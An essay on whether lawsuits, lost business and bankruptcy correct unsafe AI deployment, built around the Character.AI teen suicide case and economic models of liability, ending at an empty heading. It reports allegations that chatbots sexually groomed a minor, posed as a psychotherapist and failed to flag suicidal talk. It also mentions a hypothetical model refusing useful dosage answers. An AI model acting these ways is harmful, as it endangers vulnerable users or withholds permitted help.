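# Do Bankruptcies, Lawsuits and Damaged Reputations Give AI Developers Timely Safety Feedback?

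## The claim that markets and courts correct unsafe AI

When an AI product hurts someone, the injured person can sue the company that made it, customers and investors can leave, and a company that loses enough money closes. Lawyers and economists have long argued that such costs make manufacturers careful, and some of them expect the same of AI developers (the companies that train and release AI models). This expectation matters more in AI than in a field like civil aviation, because few rules bind AI developers before release. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that American regulation of this kind is "anemic" and that tort law will do most of the governing until that changes.

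### One case, from injury to auction

Character.AI is an app on which people talk with chatbots that play characters. In February 2024 one of its users, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbots had groomed her son sexually, that one had posed as a licensed psychotherapist, and that the platform had no means of alerting an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts. These are a plaintiff's allegations, which no jury ever evaluated.

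On the day of the filing, Character.AI introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual dialogues with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, after several more families had sued and the press had covered the story, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations on the app from 25 November 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the affected group at about 10% of 20 million users. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones.

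This is roughly how the optimistic account says things should go, but it required several things to go right. Somebody had to connect the death with the app. Garcia is a lawyer, and she had copies of messages that her son had received. A judge then had to accept that the law offers a remedy for this sort of injury, which was an open question when she filed. The press and the regulators had to take an interest. Finally, the company had to change the feature that did the harm, and its first attempt seems not to have done so. The 2024 measures dealt with sexual content, but by October 2025 the company was conceding that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If that is correct, the first remedy left the main hazard in place for thirteen months.

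It is also unclear which pressure led the company to impose the ban. Nolan (2025) presented it in *Fortune* as a response to the lawsuits, but the company cited news reports and questions from regulators in the press release that SiliconANGLE quotes. Both accounts could be true, since the lawsuits gave reporters and regulators much of their material, but an outsider cannot tell how much the courts contributed.

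In October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while a bankruptcy court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The legal problems deserve less weight than this suggests, because the company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure but that the business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. In December a bidder won the auction for the platform at just over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If the court approves the sale, the bidder intends to keep the platform running without the accounts of users under 18.

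### The argument in five premises

Put generally, the claim is that lawsuits, lost business and insolvency will correct unsafe deployment of AI in time. For that to follow, five things have to be true:

1. People notice the harms and trace them to the product.
2. The developer bears their cost.
3. The cost reaches the people who decide what to release before they have made many more risky releases.
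4. The cost falls mainly on unsafe conduct.
5. The harm is small enough to recover from.

A safety signal is any event that penalizes or informs a developer because its product was unsafe, such as a lawsuit or a loss of sales. Delay is the time between a harm and its signal reaching the people who decide on releases. Noise is the extent to which signals affect safe products or miss unsafe ones.

None of the premises is safe to assume. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved or whose system it was. Even an obvious harm may cost the developer nothing, because some harms, such as their example of election interference, fit no legal claim. Weil, whose case for liability comes up below, gives another example, in which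 a company publishes a model, foreign competitors learn from it, and a domestic rival then rushes out a dangerous system. No court would hold the first company liable for what the rival's system did.

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. They also doubt that judges and juries have the technical knowledge to tell a careful developer from a careless one, which would make verdicts a noisy signal. Courts usually rely on expert witnesses for this knowledge, but many of the leading experts on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) have close professional and social ties to the companies that build it.

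The last premise, about recovery, is easy to confuse with the one about who pays. Better insurance helps with payment but doesn't make a loss reversible. A company with enough insurance could pay in full for an accident that killed thousands of people, but the accident would still have been a terrible way to find out that the product was dangerous. Conversely, a small, reparable injury can go uncompensated because the victim cannot prove what caused it.

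The premises must also all hold for the same harm. Prompt, accurate lawsuits over chatbot injuries offer little reassurance about a danger that first appears as a catastrophe, and a developer that learns of a fault quickly may still leave it alone if somebody else pays for the damage. But the premises need not hold perfectly. A developer may take care even though some victims never sue, provided that the others sue often enough and win enough. Each premise is therefore a matter of degree, and the claim may well hold for some kinds of harm and not others. Later sections test the premises against the record of older industries and of AI.

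### Deterrence and feedback

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse deterrence with feedback. Deterrence occurs when a company takes more care now to avoid losses it can foresee. Feedback occurs when a company learns something it did not know from a harm that has already happened.

The difference matters most when courts are slow, because a slow court can still deter a developer, but the developer learns from it late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer releases a model every four months and a court takes four years to reach a verdict. The developer will have released about a dozen more models by then. If it knew from the start that a certain fault would cost it $50 million, the delay makes little difference, since it had reason to remove the fault before the first release. If nobody knew about the fault and only the verdict could reveal it, all of those models may contain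 it.

Defenders of liability rely on deterrence for this reason. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that the expectation of liability shapes AI companies' decisions even without actual awards. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less enthusiastic about liability, but concede that slow litigation can even help, because companies also fear long, expensive lawsuits.

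But a company has to foresee a future cost to fear it. A developer that underestimates the danger of its model will also underestimate its liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies keenest to release may be the ones that judge their models safest, however irrationally, rather than the ones whose models are safest. Legal uncertainty weakens the fear further. When Setzer was using Character.AI, a developer could reasonably have doubted whether product liability applied to a chatbot at all. Weil suggests that legislatures could address both problems by setting the rules in advance and requiring insurance, so that an underwriter with its own money at stake also has to judge the risk.

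Feedback can arrive before a verdict. Character Technologies acted on the day Garcia filed, seven months before any judge ruled on her claims. The delay was the eight months between the death and the filing. It is debatable how much the company learned from the complaint that it could not have found out earlier, since the conversations took place on its own platform. The lawsuit arguably brought attention more than information. That is still useful, but it is different from revealing an unknown hazard, and it depends on somebody having been hurt first.

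### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong for which an injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges develop case by case, so a developer can face somewhat different rules in each state. Tort law applies to new technologies without a new statute.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. According to AI Frontiers, courts consider how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the potential harm was, and how burdensome the missing safeguard would have been. A company that ignores its industry's usual safety practices gives the plaintiff strong evidence. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and seldom add new ones.

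Product liability law holds sellers responsible for defective design, manufacture or warnings. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of rules that ignore fault and rules that closely resemble negligence, although people often call it strict. It is not settled whether product liability covers software. In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that Character.AI is a product for claims about defects in the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let various others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether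 the law would then give a remedy, so she did not find that the app was defective.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. It is the main way a company's private knowledge gets out, but that knowledge may reach only a few people. Garcia's lawyers reviewed messages that her son wrote minutes before he died. She told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read them because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

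Most viable claims end in a settlement, in which the defendant usually pays and the plaintiff drops the case. This saves both sides a trial but doesn't change the law. Because the parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026, no jury will decide in that case whether Character.AI's design was defective, and other developers will have one fewer precedent to guide them.

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish or deter. The plaintiff must normally show malice or recklessness. Weil would relax this requirement so that courts could also make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened.

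A deployer, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, builds or runs a product on a model that another company trained. Someone hurt by the product may sue the deployer, the developer or both, and courts have not yet settled how to divide liability between them. A company can also change roles. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers, taken from Koebler's reporting, which say that Character Technologies used to build its own models but later adapted open-weight models to save money. The makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for others to use. Character Technologies thus moved from being a developer towards being a deployer, while its users kept using the same app.

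### Who thinks what

Weil wants tort law at the centre of AI governance. He argues that developers impose risks on others without paying for them, and that the direct remedy is to make them pay, preferably through strict liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some fixes, as the best basis for AI liability. But he thinks that no liability rule is enough on its own and that regulation before harm occurs is "urgently required".

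Dean Ball, a policy analyst, is sceptical of leaving AI standards to injury lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. In return for certification, developers would receive some protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that where market pressure and regulation are already strong, product liability adds little safety and its legal costs may well exceed its benefits. They were writing about products in general, and their argument is hard to apply to AI if Ramakrishnan is right that AI regulation is weak.

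Weil and Ramakrishnan's disagreement over strict liability centres on who gets the benefits of AI. Ramakrishnan worries that developers will hold back useful capabilities if they are liable for every harm while much of the good their models do goes to other people. Weil replies that governments can subsidise those benefits directly, and that a negligence rule requires only precautions that are already well established. He considers that too little for frontier AI, where nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

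They differ more deeply over what the law can fix. Weil admits that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible, but he believes courts or legislatures could solve this by changing the rules on damages. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability rules would be enough. He also objects that liability can reduce safety feedback, because a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to avoid investigating its own risks or to keep quiet about what it finds. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. But by 2026 he was writing that, as they do emerge, relying on liability as the main safeguard will become "increasingly untenable".

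## How the threat of liability is supposed to make developers careful

Economists have reduced deterrence to a short piece of arithmetic, which also helps to locate the points at which it can fail.

### The care model

A company can spend money on care, for instance by testing a product for longer or by adding safeguards. Let x be the amount it spends, p(x) the chance that the product then causes harm, and L the size of the harm in money. More care makes harm less likely, but each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. Leaving production costs aside, the total cost to the company and its potential victims together is

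x + p(x)·L

The socially best level of care minimizes this sum. It rarely makes harm as unlikely as possible, because at some point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. *Products Liability* (Geistfeld, 1997) explains that a product is optimally safe when the last dollar of safety spending reduces expected injury costs by exactly one dollar. In symbols, −p′(x)·L = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the chance of harm per extra dollar of care.

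The table is an illustration with invented numbers, for a harm of $10 million.

| Spending on care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| $0.5 million | 20% | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| $1.0 million | 10% | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| $2.0 million | 5% | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

The best choice is to spend $1 million. If the company never has to pay for harm to other people, it considers only its own spending, so it spends nothing. If it must pay the full $10 million whenever the harm occurs, its expected cost is the total in the last column, so it spends $1 million out of self-interest. Under strict liability, a court can create this incentive without understanding the product. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) points out that the court only has to observe the harm.

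### Negligence and the Hand test

In a negligence suit, a court has to decide how much care was reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under his formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by its size, L.

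When a precaution only reduces a risk, P is the reduction in probability. In the table, raising spending on care from $0.5 million to $1 million costs an extra $0.5 million and removes $1 million of expected harm, so stopping at $0.5 million would be negligent. Raising it to $2 million costs another $1 million but removes only $0.5 million of expected harm, so the law does not require it. The Hand test therefore sets the standard at $1 million, which is also the best level for society.

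A company that meets this standard spends $1 million and owes nothing if the harm still occurs. If it spends only $0.5 million, it remains liable and its expected cost is $2.5 million, so meeting the standard is cheaper. The economist John Prather Brown showed in 1973 that negligence and strict liability both lead to the best level of care if courts set the standard correctly. Victims bear the remaining 10% risk of harm under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability.

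Negligence also demands more of the court, which must determine both the best level of care and how much care the company took. Shavell notes that a court cannot include in its standard what it cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An AI example might be how hard a team tried to make a model misbehave before release, which is harder to establish afterwards than the number of tests it ran. A strictly liable company has reason to take such hidden precautions too, because it pays for the harm whether or not the court can observe them.

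### How much of a risky activity to do

Besides deciding how carefully to act, the company decides how much of the activity to do, for example how many products to release and how many people to offer them to. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compared the incentives that the two rules create, and the standard economic argument for strict liability still rests on the distinction between care and activity.

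Suppose, continuing with the invented numbers, that each release is worth $1.5 million to the company before it pays for care. With the best level of care, a release costs $1 million in precautions and still causes $1 million of expected harm. Its full cost of $2 million is more than it is worth, so it should not happen. A strictly liable company would lose money on the release and would hold back. Under negligence, the company spends $1 million on precautions, escapes liability and makes $0.5 million, so it goes ahead with this release and the next.

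Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shops because it is prettier, which exposes more pedestrians to danger however carefully he drives. Few judges would let a jury find him negligent for the detour. Strict liability would make him weigh the view against the extra risk.

The gap between the rules grows with the harm that remains after a company has taken reasonable care. If Weil is right about the state of safety research, that gap should be large for frontier AI, because a good deal of expected harm would remain even if the developer were careful.

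### Victims who never collect, and victims who wait

The care model works because the company expects to pay L, the full harm, as soon as the harm occurs. In practice some victims never collect anything and the others wait. If a victim receives compensation with probability q, after T years, and the company discounts future costs at a yearly rate r, then a harm of L costs the company only

q·L/(1+r)^T

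Several things can make q low. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or a lawsuit may cost more than it would bring in. Shavell gives an example in which a company could spend $1 to cut the chance of a $100 harm from certainty to 1%. If suing costs the victim $200, nobody sues, the company does nothing, and society loses $100. If victims were willing to sue, the company would take the precaution, and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would be $4. The victim has no reason to consider this benefit, because his own accident has already happened when he decides whether to sue.

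Uncertainty about causes can also lower q, because courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If other causes are so common that the probability that a company caused any particular harm is always below 50%, the company can expect to pay nothing, even though it causes some of the harm.

This example, again with invented numbers, shows how low detection and delay combine. Suppose a safeguard costs $0.8 million and prevents a 50% chance of a $10 million harm, so it is worth $5 million to society. Suppose also that victims collect one time in five (q = 0.2).

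| | Saving to the company from the safeguard | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All victims collect at once | $5.0 million | adopt |
| One in five collects, at once | $1.0 million | adopt |
| All collect, after six years, at r = 15% | about $2.2 million | adopt |
| One in five collects, after six years, at r = 15% | about $0.43 million | skip |

Low detection or delay alone would not change the decision here, but together they do, because their effects multiply. Low detection removes most of the safeguard's expected profit, and a delay of about 19 months then removes the rest. The result does not depend on the company being unusually impatient, since even at a discount rate of 5%, the saving after six years is about $0.75 million, less than the safeguard's price. The formula leaves out the company's own legal costs, which would add somewhat to the saving. A cheap enough safeguard would still be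 profitable despite both problems, so delay and poor detection first distort decisions where the expected saving is only slightly more than the price.

A developer also has some influence over q. Ramakrishnan considers a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights, or trained parameters, and offering access through its own servers, which can keep records of use. If a criminal uses the published weights in a cyberattack, the victims will find it harder to prove which model he used. The developer therefore has a perverse incentive to choose the release that may be riskier. Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, a court might at least hold that choice against the developer.

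### Raising damages to make up the difference

If only some victims collect, a court can restore the incentive by awarding more to those who do. Let D be the damages in a successful case. The company then expects to pay q·D for each harm. Setting this equal to L gives

D = L/q

so damages should be 1/q times the harm. In the example, where q is 0.2, a court would award $50 million for a $10 million harm. Shavell derives this multiplier as a justification for punitive damages, and refers to earlier work that includes a 1998 article he wrote with Polinsky. He would apply it to a company that dumps toxic waste at night, but not to one that causes harm in plain view. In the second case q is close to 1, and extra damages would only make the company too cautious, at least under strict liability.

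But American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. A merely careless developer would usually pay no multiplier, even if its harms were difficult to trace, while a reckless one might pay a large multiplier even if all its victims came forward. To apply the formula, a court would also have to estimate how many victims never came forward, with little information about them.

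To offset the delay as well, damages would have to be L·(1+r)^T/q, or about $116 million in the example. This may be more than the US Constitution allows. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be acceptable.

Interest is a simpler remedy for delay. If the court adds interest at a yearly rate i from the date of the harm, the company's expected cost for each harm becomes q·L·((1+i)/(1+r))^T. If i equals r, the delay makes no difference, because the debt grows as fast as the company discounts it. If i is lower, interest offsets only part of the delay's effect. If interest is 5% and the company discounts at 15%, the safeguard saves about $0.58 million, and the company still skips it. The court would have to add interest of nearly 11% a year to change that decision.

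The date from which interest starts matters as much as the rate. Interest that runs only from the judgment does not cover the years before it. In 2010, Polinsky and Shavell reported in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that American courts do not always award interest for those years, and cited a legal treatise that says many states exclude it in injury and wrongful-death cases. They were concerned that victims receive too little, but the defendant also keeps the interest that the victim is not awarded.

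### What the company has to know

The care model describes a company that knows its risks, can pay for the harm it does, and can predict the courts. Knowledge of the risks is perhaps the most doubtful of these for a new AI model. The company works from its own estimate of p(x). Suppose it believes the chances of harm are a tenth of the true values in the first table. It then expects to lose $0.5 million if it takes no care, and $0.7 million in care and damages if it spends $0.5 million on care, so it will spend nothing, even though every victim would collect in full and at once. Higher damages would help only if they happened to offset the company's underestimate.

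A company that cannot pay L takes account only of what it has to lose, which weakens the incentive most for the largest harms.

Mistakes by the courts can make companies more or less careful. Shavell shows that if judges and juries make small random mistakes in assessing care, companies tend to take more care than the standard requires, to guard against a wrong verdict. If companies can foresee that the standard will be too low, they will do only what it requires. If the standard is far too high, a company may ignore it, accept liability and choose the best level of care anyway.

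Doubt about whether the law gives victims any claim at all, by contrast, has the same effect as a lower q. If a developer sees a 50% chance that courts will reject a whole class of claims, it will halve the amount it expects to pay on them. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

### Prices and customers

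Liability can also work through prices. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a widget that costs $10 to make and does an average of $1 of harm to its owner. Its full cost is $11, so only people who value it at more than $11 should buy one. If buyers believe that the harm averages 75 cents, somebody who values the widget at $10.85 will buy it and end up 15 cents worse off. If the maker has to pay for the harm, it will charge $11, and buyers can decide correctly without knowing the risk. Polinsky and Shavell call this the price-signalling benefit of liability. They add that prices must also cover legal expenses, which average more than a dollar for every dollar that victims receive, so liability can push prices too high.

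The argument applies to only part of the AI industry. Many people use chatbots for free, so they get no warning from the price. A developer with high liability costs might restrict the free version or start charging for it, but until then only paying customers, such as businesses that build on its model, receive the price signal.

When customers understand a product's risks, liability is less necessary to make the company careful. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and saves the user $100 in accident losses. Buyers who know this will pay $25 more for a saw with a guard, and a company that sells saws without one must cut its price or lose sales. The company therefore already bears its customers' losses. If the law also makes it pay damages, buyers who expect compensation stop insisting on a lower price, so the company still bears the losses only once.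 Liability then adds lawyers' fees without strengthening the incentive to fit a guard.

This depends on customers being able to tell a safer product from a more dangerous one. Shavell shows that if they know only the average risk of all similar products, no seller can charge more for extra safety, and without liability none will provide it. Geistfeld points out that consumers could need a long time to notice from their own use that an unsafe product doubles their risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Similarly, someone who has had a hundred harmless conversations with a chatbot has learned very little about a danger that affects one user in many thousands.

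Customers give no such protection against harm to third parties, who neither buy nor use the product. If an oil spill ruins fishermen's catch, they cannot punish the oil company by buying less from it. The same is true of a person and an AI developer if a thief uses the developer's model to steal that person's savings. Polinsky and Shavell, who are otherwise sceptical of product liability, think the case for liability is stronger for such harm. Whether customers and courts actually made older products safer is an empirical question.

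### Negligence or strict liability for AI developers

Strict liability looks like the better rule on the arguments so far, because it leaves courts with less to decide and also controls the amount of risky activity. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because of misuse by other people and benefits that the developer does not capture.

On misuse, he imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, which he thinks virtually no court would accept. He also imagines a university that takes a copy of a model, adapts it carelessly to diagnose rare diseases, and harms a patient. The university should perhaps pay, but if the original developer also had to pay, it would be less willing to share its models for such uses. A developer of driving software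 can more or less list the ways its product might go wrong, but a general-purpose model has far more possible misuses, which makes them harder to foresee or insure against.

His point about benefits exposes a gap in the care model, which includes the harm a product does to others but not the good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model's answers to questions about medicine doses are worth $3 million to the public, earn the developer $0.5 million, and cause $1 million of expected harm. Society is better off with the answers, but a strictly liable developer loses money on them and will make the model refuse. Under negligence, a court that counts the whole $3 million should find it reasonable to provide the answers, so the developer can keep doing so.

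Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, proposes the same solution to this problem as Weil, which is to combine strict liability with subsidies. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about the dosage answers, since the developer would receive the money whether or not the model gave them. Only a subsidy tied to that capability would change the decision, and he doubts that any agency has the expertise to run such a scheme. This seems right, but a court that applies negligence, the rule he prefers, also has to judge the value of the capability, with a jury and opposing experts. The advantage of negligence is that courts need to value only the capabilities that come up in lawsuits.

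They also disagree about whether a developer can be negligent simply for releasing a model. Weil, as Ramakrishnan reports him, says it cannot, because a court asks which precaution the developer failed to take, and there may be none for behaviour that science cannot yet predict. Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That reasoning answers Weil for releases that are plainly too dangerous, but not for releases that are each reasonable yet together cause a large amount of harm for which the developer never pays.

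Under existing doctrine, strict liability becomes less likely as dangerous models become more common. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, does not count activities in common usage as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects highly dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make them increasingly difficult to classify that way. Shavell considers it a mistake to restrict strict liability to uncommon activities. The restriction is hard to defend under the care model, because an activity does not become less harmful when more companies take it up.

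Negligence can give a company a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does when some victims never collect, because a company that meets the standard of care owes nothing. If 40% of victims in the first table collect, the company's cheapest choice under strict liability falls to $0.5 million of care, for an expected total cost of $1.3 million. Under negligence, it does better to spend $1 million on care and avoid liability. If only 20% collect, this advantage disappears, and the company spends $0.5 million on care under either rule.

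But the share of victims who collect may depend on the liability rule. Under negligence the plaintiff must prove fault, and Ramakrishnan accepts that this adds expense and uncertainty, lowers settlements and may stop some people from suing. He proposes that when a model malfunctions badly, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the court should let the jury infer negligence from the malfunction alone. That would bring negligence close to strict liability for the worst failures, though the developer could still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

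## Whether liability made other products safer

The care model predicts that liability makes companies more careful, but not by how much. Economists have tried to measure the effect in fields where people have sued for generations. They can seldom compare places with and without liability, so most study what happened when a legislature or court made liability somewhat heavier or lighter. Many of these studies found no effect, but that result is hard to interpret because a small change in liability may do little even where liability as a whole makes products much safer.

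### Injuries at work

Some of the largest estimates of liability's effect on safety come from the workplace. In the 1910s many American states replaced negligence suits against employers with workers' compensation, a form of strict liability in which the employer pays limited benefits for injuries on the job. Employers insure against these payments, and a large employer's premium usually rises with its own claims.

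*Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), by the economists Viscusi and Moore, related job deaths to the benefits that injured workers could collect, using 1982 survey data and new federal figures on deaths at work. It estimated that death rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. In a later study, the same economists compared death rates in states before and after those states raised benefits. They concluded that the system cuts job deaths by about 33%, according to Gary Schwartz's review of the evidence on deterrence, *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (1994). This implies that deaths would rise by about half without the system. Both estimates extrapolate from higher and lower benefits to no benefits at all, and the gap between them shows how rough they are, though even the lower one is substantial.

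In 1908 Congress made it easier for injured railway workers to sue their employers. According to one study that Schwartz cites, the law saved as many as 32,000 lives over 72 years. The risk managers of two large railways also told Schwartz in interviews that their companies had introduced hearing protection after workers began to bring significant numbers of claims for hearing loss. The claims served as feedback as well as deterrence, because they drew attention to a harm that the companies had been neglecting.

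Studies of the switch from negligence to workers' compensation disagree. One found that deaths fell, while another, mostly about coal mines, found that accidents rose. Schwartz does not think this is evidence against deterrence, because economic theory does not establish which system gives employers better incentives. It does suggest that having some liability matters more than what kind it is.

### Driving under no-fault insurance

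Under no-fault insurance, injured drivers collect from their own insurers no matter who caused the crash, and give up some of their right to sue. If liability makes people drive more carefully, crashes should become more common after a state adopts no-fault.

Early studies of no-fault laws conflicted. Schwartz reports a 1980 estimate that strong no-fault laws raised a state's road deaths by more than 10%, and four studies from 1985 to 1992 that found no increase. The earlier research did not fully account for other causes of fatal accidents, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. States also choose whether to adopt no-fault, and those that do may already have had unusually dangerous or safe roads.

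Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, allowed for that choice in a study of fatal accidents in all American states from 1968 to 1994. In an earlier version covering 1982 to 1994, they found significantly higher fatal accident rates under no-fault than under tort. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used a statistical method with a similar purpose on data from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that the cut in drivers' liability under no-fault laws raised road deaths by about 6%. They also found that car insurance itself leads to more deaths, which makes sense if drivers take less care when an insurer pays for their crashes.

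American no-fault laws still allow suits for serious injuries. Quebec abolished injury suits between drivers altogether, which makes it a better test. Schwartz describes two studies of the change. One estimated that fatal accidents rose by 7% and injury accidents by almost 32%. The other put both increases at about 10%. The first study attributed the extra deaths mostly to a simultaneous change in insurance pricing, which ended higher premiums for groups such as teenage drivers.

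If he is right, drivers respond more to the premium than to the prospect of a lawsuit. Evidence from California in the 1980s also suggests this. As liability insurance for teenagers grew expensive over the decade, their share of drivers fell from 7% to 5%, and their share of injury accidents fell from nearly 17% to 12%. Other factors contributed, but high premiums seem to have kept some of the riskiest drivers off the road. In the care model, strict liability reduces the amount of a risky activity in this way. Premiums can have the same effect even though drivers are liable only for negligence, because an insurer charges for the whole expected cost of covering a driver, and a teenager cannot avoid that charge by promising to be careful.

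### Medical malpractice

Researchers have studied the effect of liability most in medicine, where they have also found the least sign of one. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared the quality of care with doctors' risk of liability, and most found no association. The review found no evidence that greater liability risk goes with fewer avoidable hospital stays or readmissions. Twelve studies looked at other measures, such as patient safety indicators and patient satisfaction. Seven found no association, and five found one in some of their analyses.

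*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same journal, warned that the method may have biased the review towards finding no effect. Mello and colleagues had pooled many kinds of change, including subtle reforms of state law, and doctors tend to understand the law poorly and not to notice when their exposure changes. Schwartz gives an example from Canada, where a leading court decision widened doctors' duty to warn patients of risks. Two years later, only 26% of surgeons had heard of the decision, but almost 60% of those who had, or about 15% of all surgeons, had changed their practice.

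The standard of care the law sets may also matter more than the size of the damages. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (2016), Frakes and Jena found evidence in hospital discharge records that treatment may improve when the law starts to expect a higher clinical standard. They found no evidence that treatment got worse after states capped damages for pain and suffering, or after reforms that arguably tolerated lower-quality care.

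The newest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), draws on more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce doctors' malpractice risk and the quantity of many services, without making patients worse off. If so, some of the care that liability had encouraged was wasted. A hospital association funded the work, and hospitals gain from such caps, but the conclusion about patients agrees with the earlier reviews. The review also describes a study of military doctors whose active-duty patients cannot sue them for malpractice. These doctors performed fewer diagnostic procedures, so liability does change what doctors do, but it is less clear that it makes patients safer.

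There are exceptions. Courts almost always find for the patient when a surgeon leaves an instrument inside the body, and Schwartz reports that by 1994 about a quarter of hospitals had installed computer systems to track instruments. In 1985, largely because of the threat of liability, hospitals affiliated with Harvard adopted a strict system for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, and anaesthetic accidents there fell sharply. In both cases doctors knew which mistake led to lawsuits and how to prevent it. For most of their work they know only that some expert witness might criticise them. Most doctors also have broad liability insurance whose price does not depend on their own record.

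### Planes, cars and vaccines

Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical of product liability partly because of evidence from three industries in which lawsuits multiplied between the 1970s and the late 1980s. They report that researchers looked for safety improvements in each industry and found none.

Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for decades, but it fell more slowly after strict liability was introduced. A later study found that strict liability raised the accident rate. Higher prices had reduced sales of new planes, so people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. Sales fell from 17,811 planes in 1978 to 1,143 in 1988, and Cessna, a leading manufacturer, suspended production of several models in 1986.

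John Graham tested whether product liability had affected American road deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found no statistically detectable effect. He also studied five car safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a collision. In each case, he judged that other pressures would eventually have led manufacturers to make the improvement without liability. They had responded mainly to regulators and to fear for their reputation with customers, although liability had sometimes brought the change sooner.

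The third product is the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Lawsuits against its manufacturers rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. Its price rose twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children received it. If those numbers are right, the lawsuits probably did more harm than good to children's health.

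Polinsky and Shavell weigh these results against the cost of the system. In one national survey they cite, victims receive 46 cents of every dollar that defendants pay in tort cases. The estimates for asbestos cases are 37 and 42 cents. In the vaccine cases, legal costs came to about five dollars for each dollar of compensation. The safety benefit would have to be fairly large to justify these costs, unless compensating victims is worth the expense in itself.

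### The reply and the rejoinder

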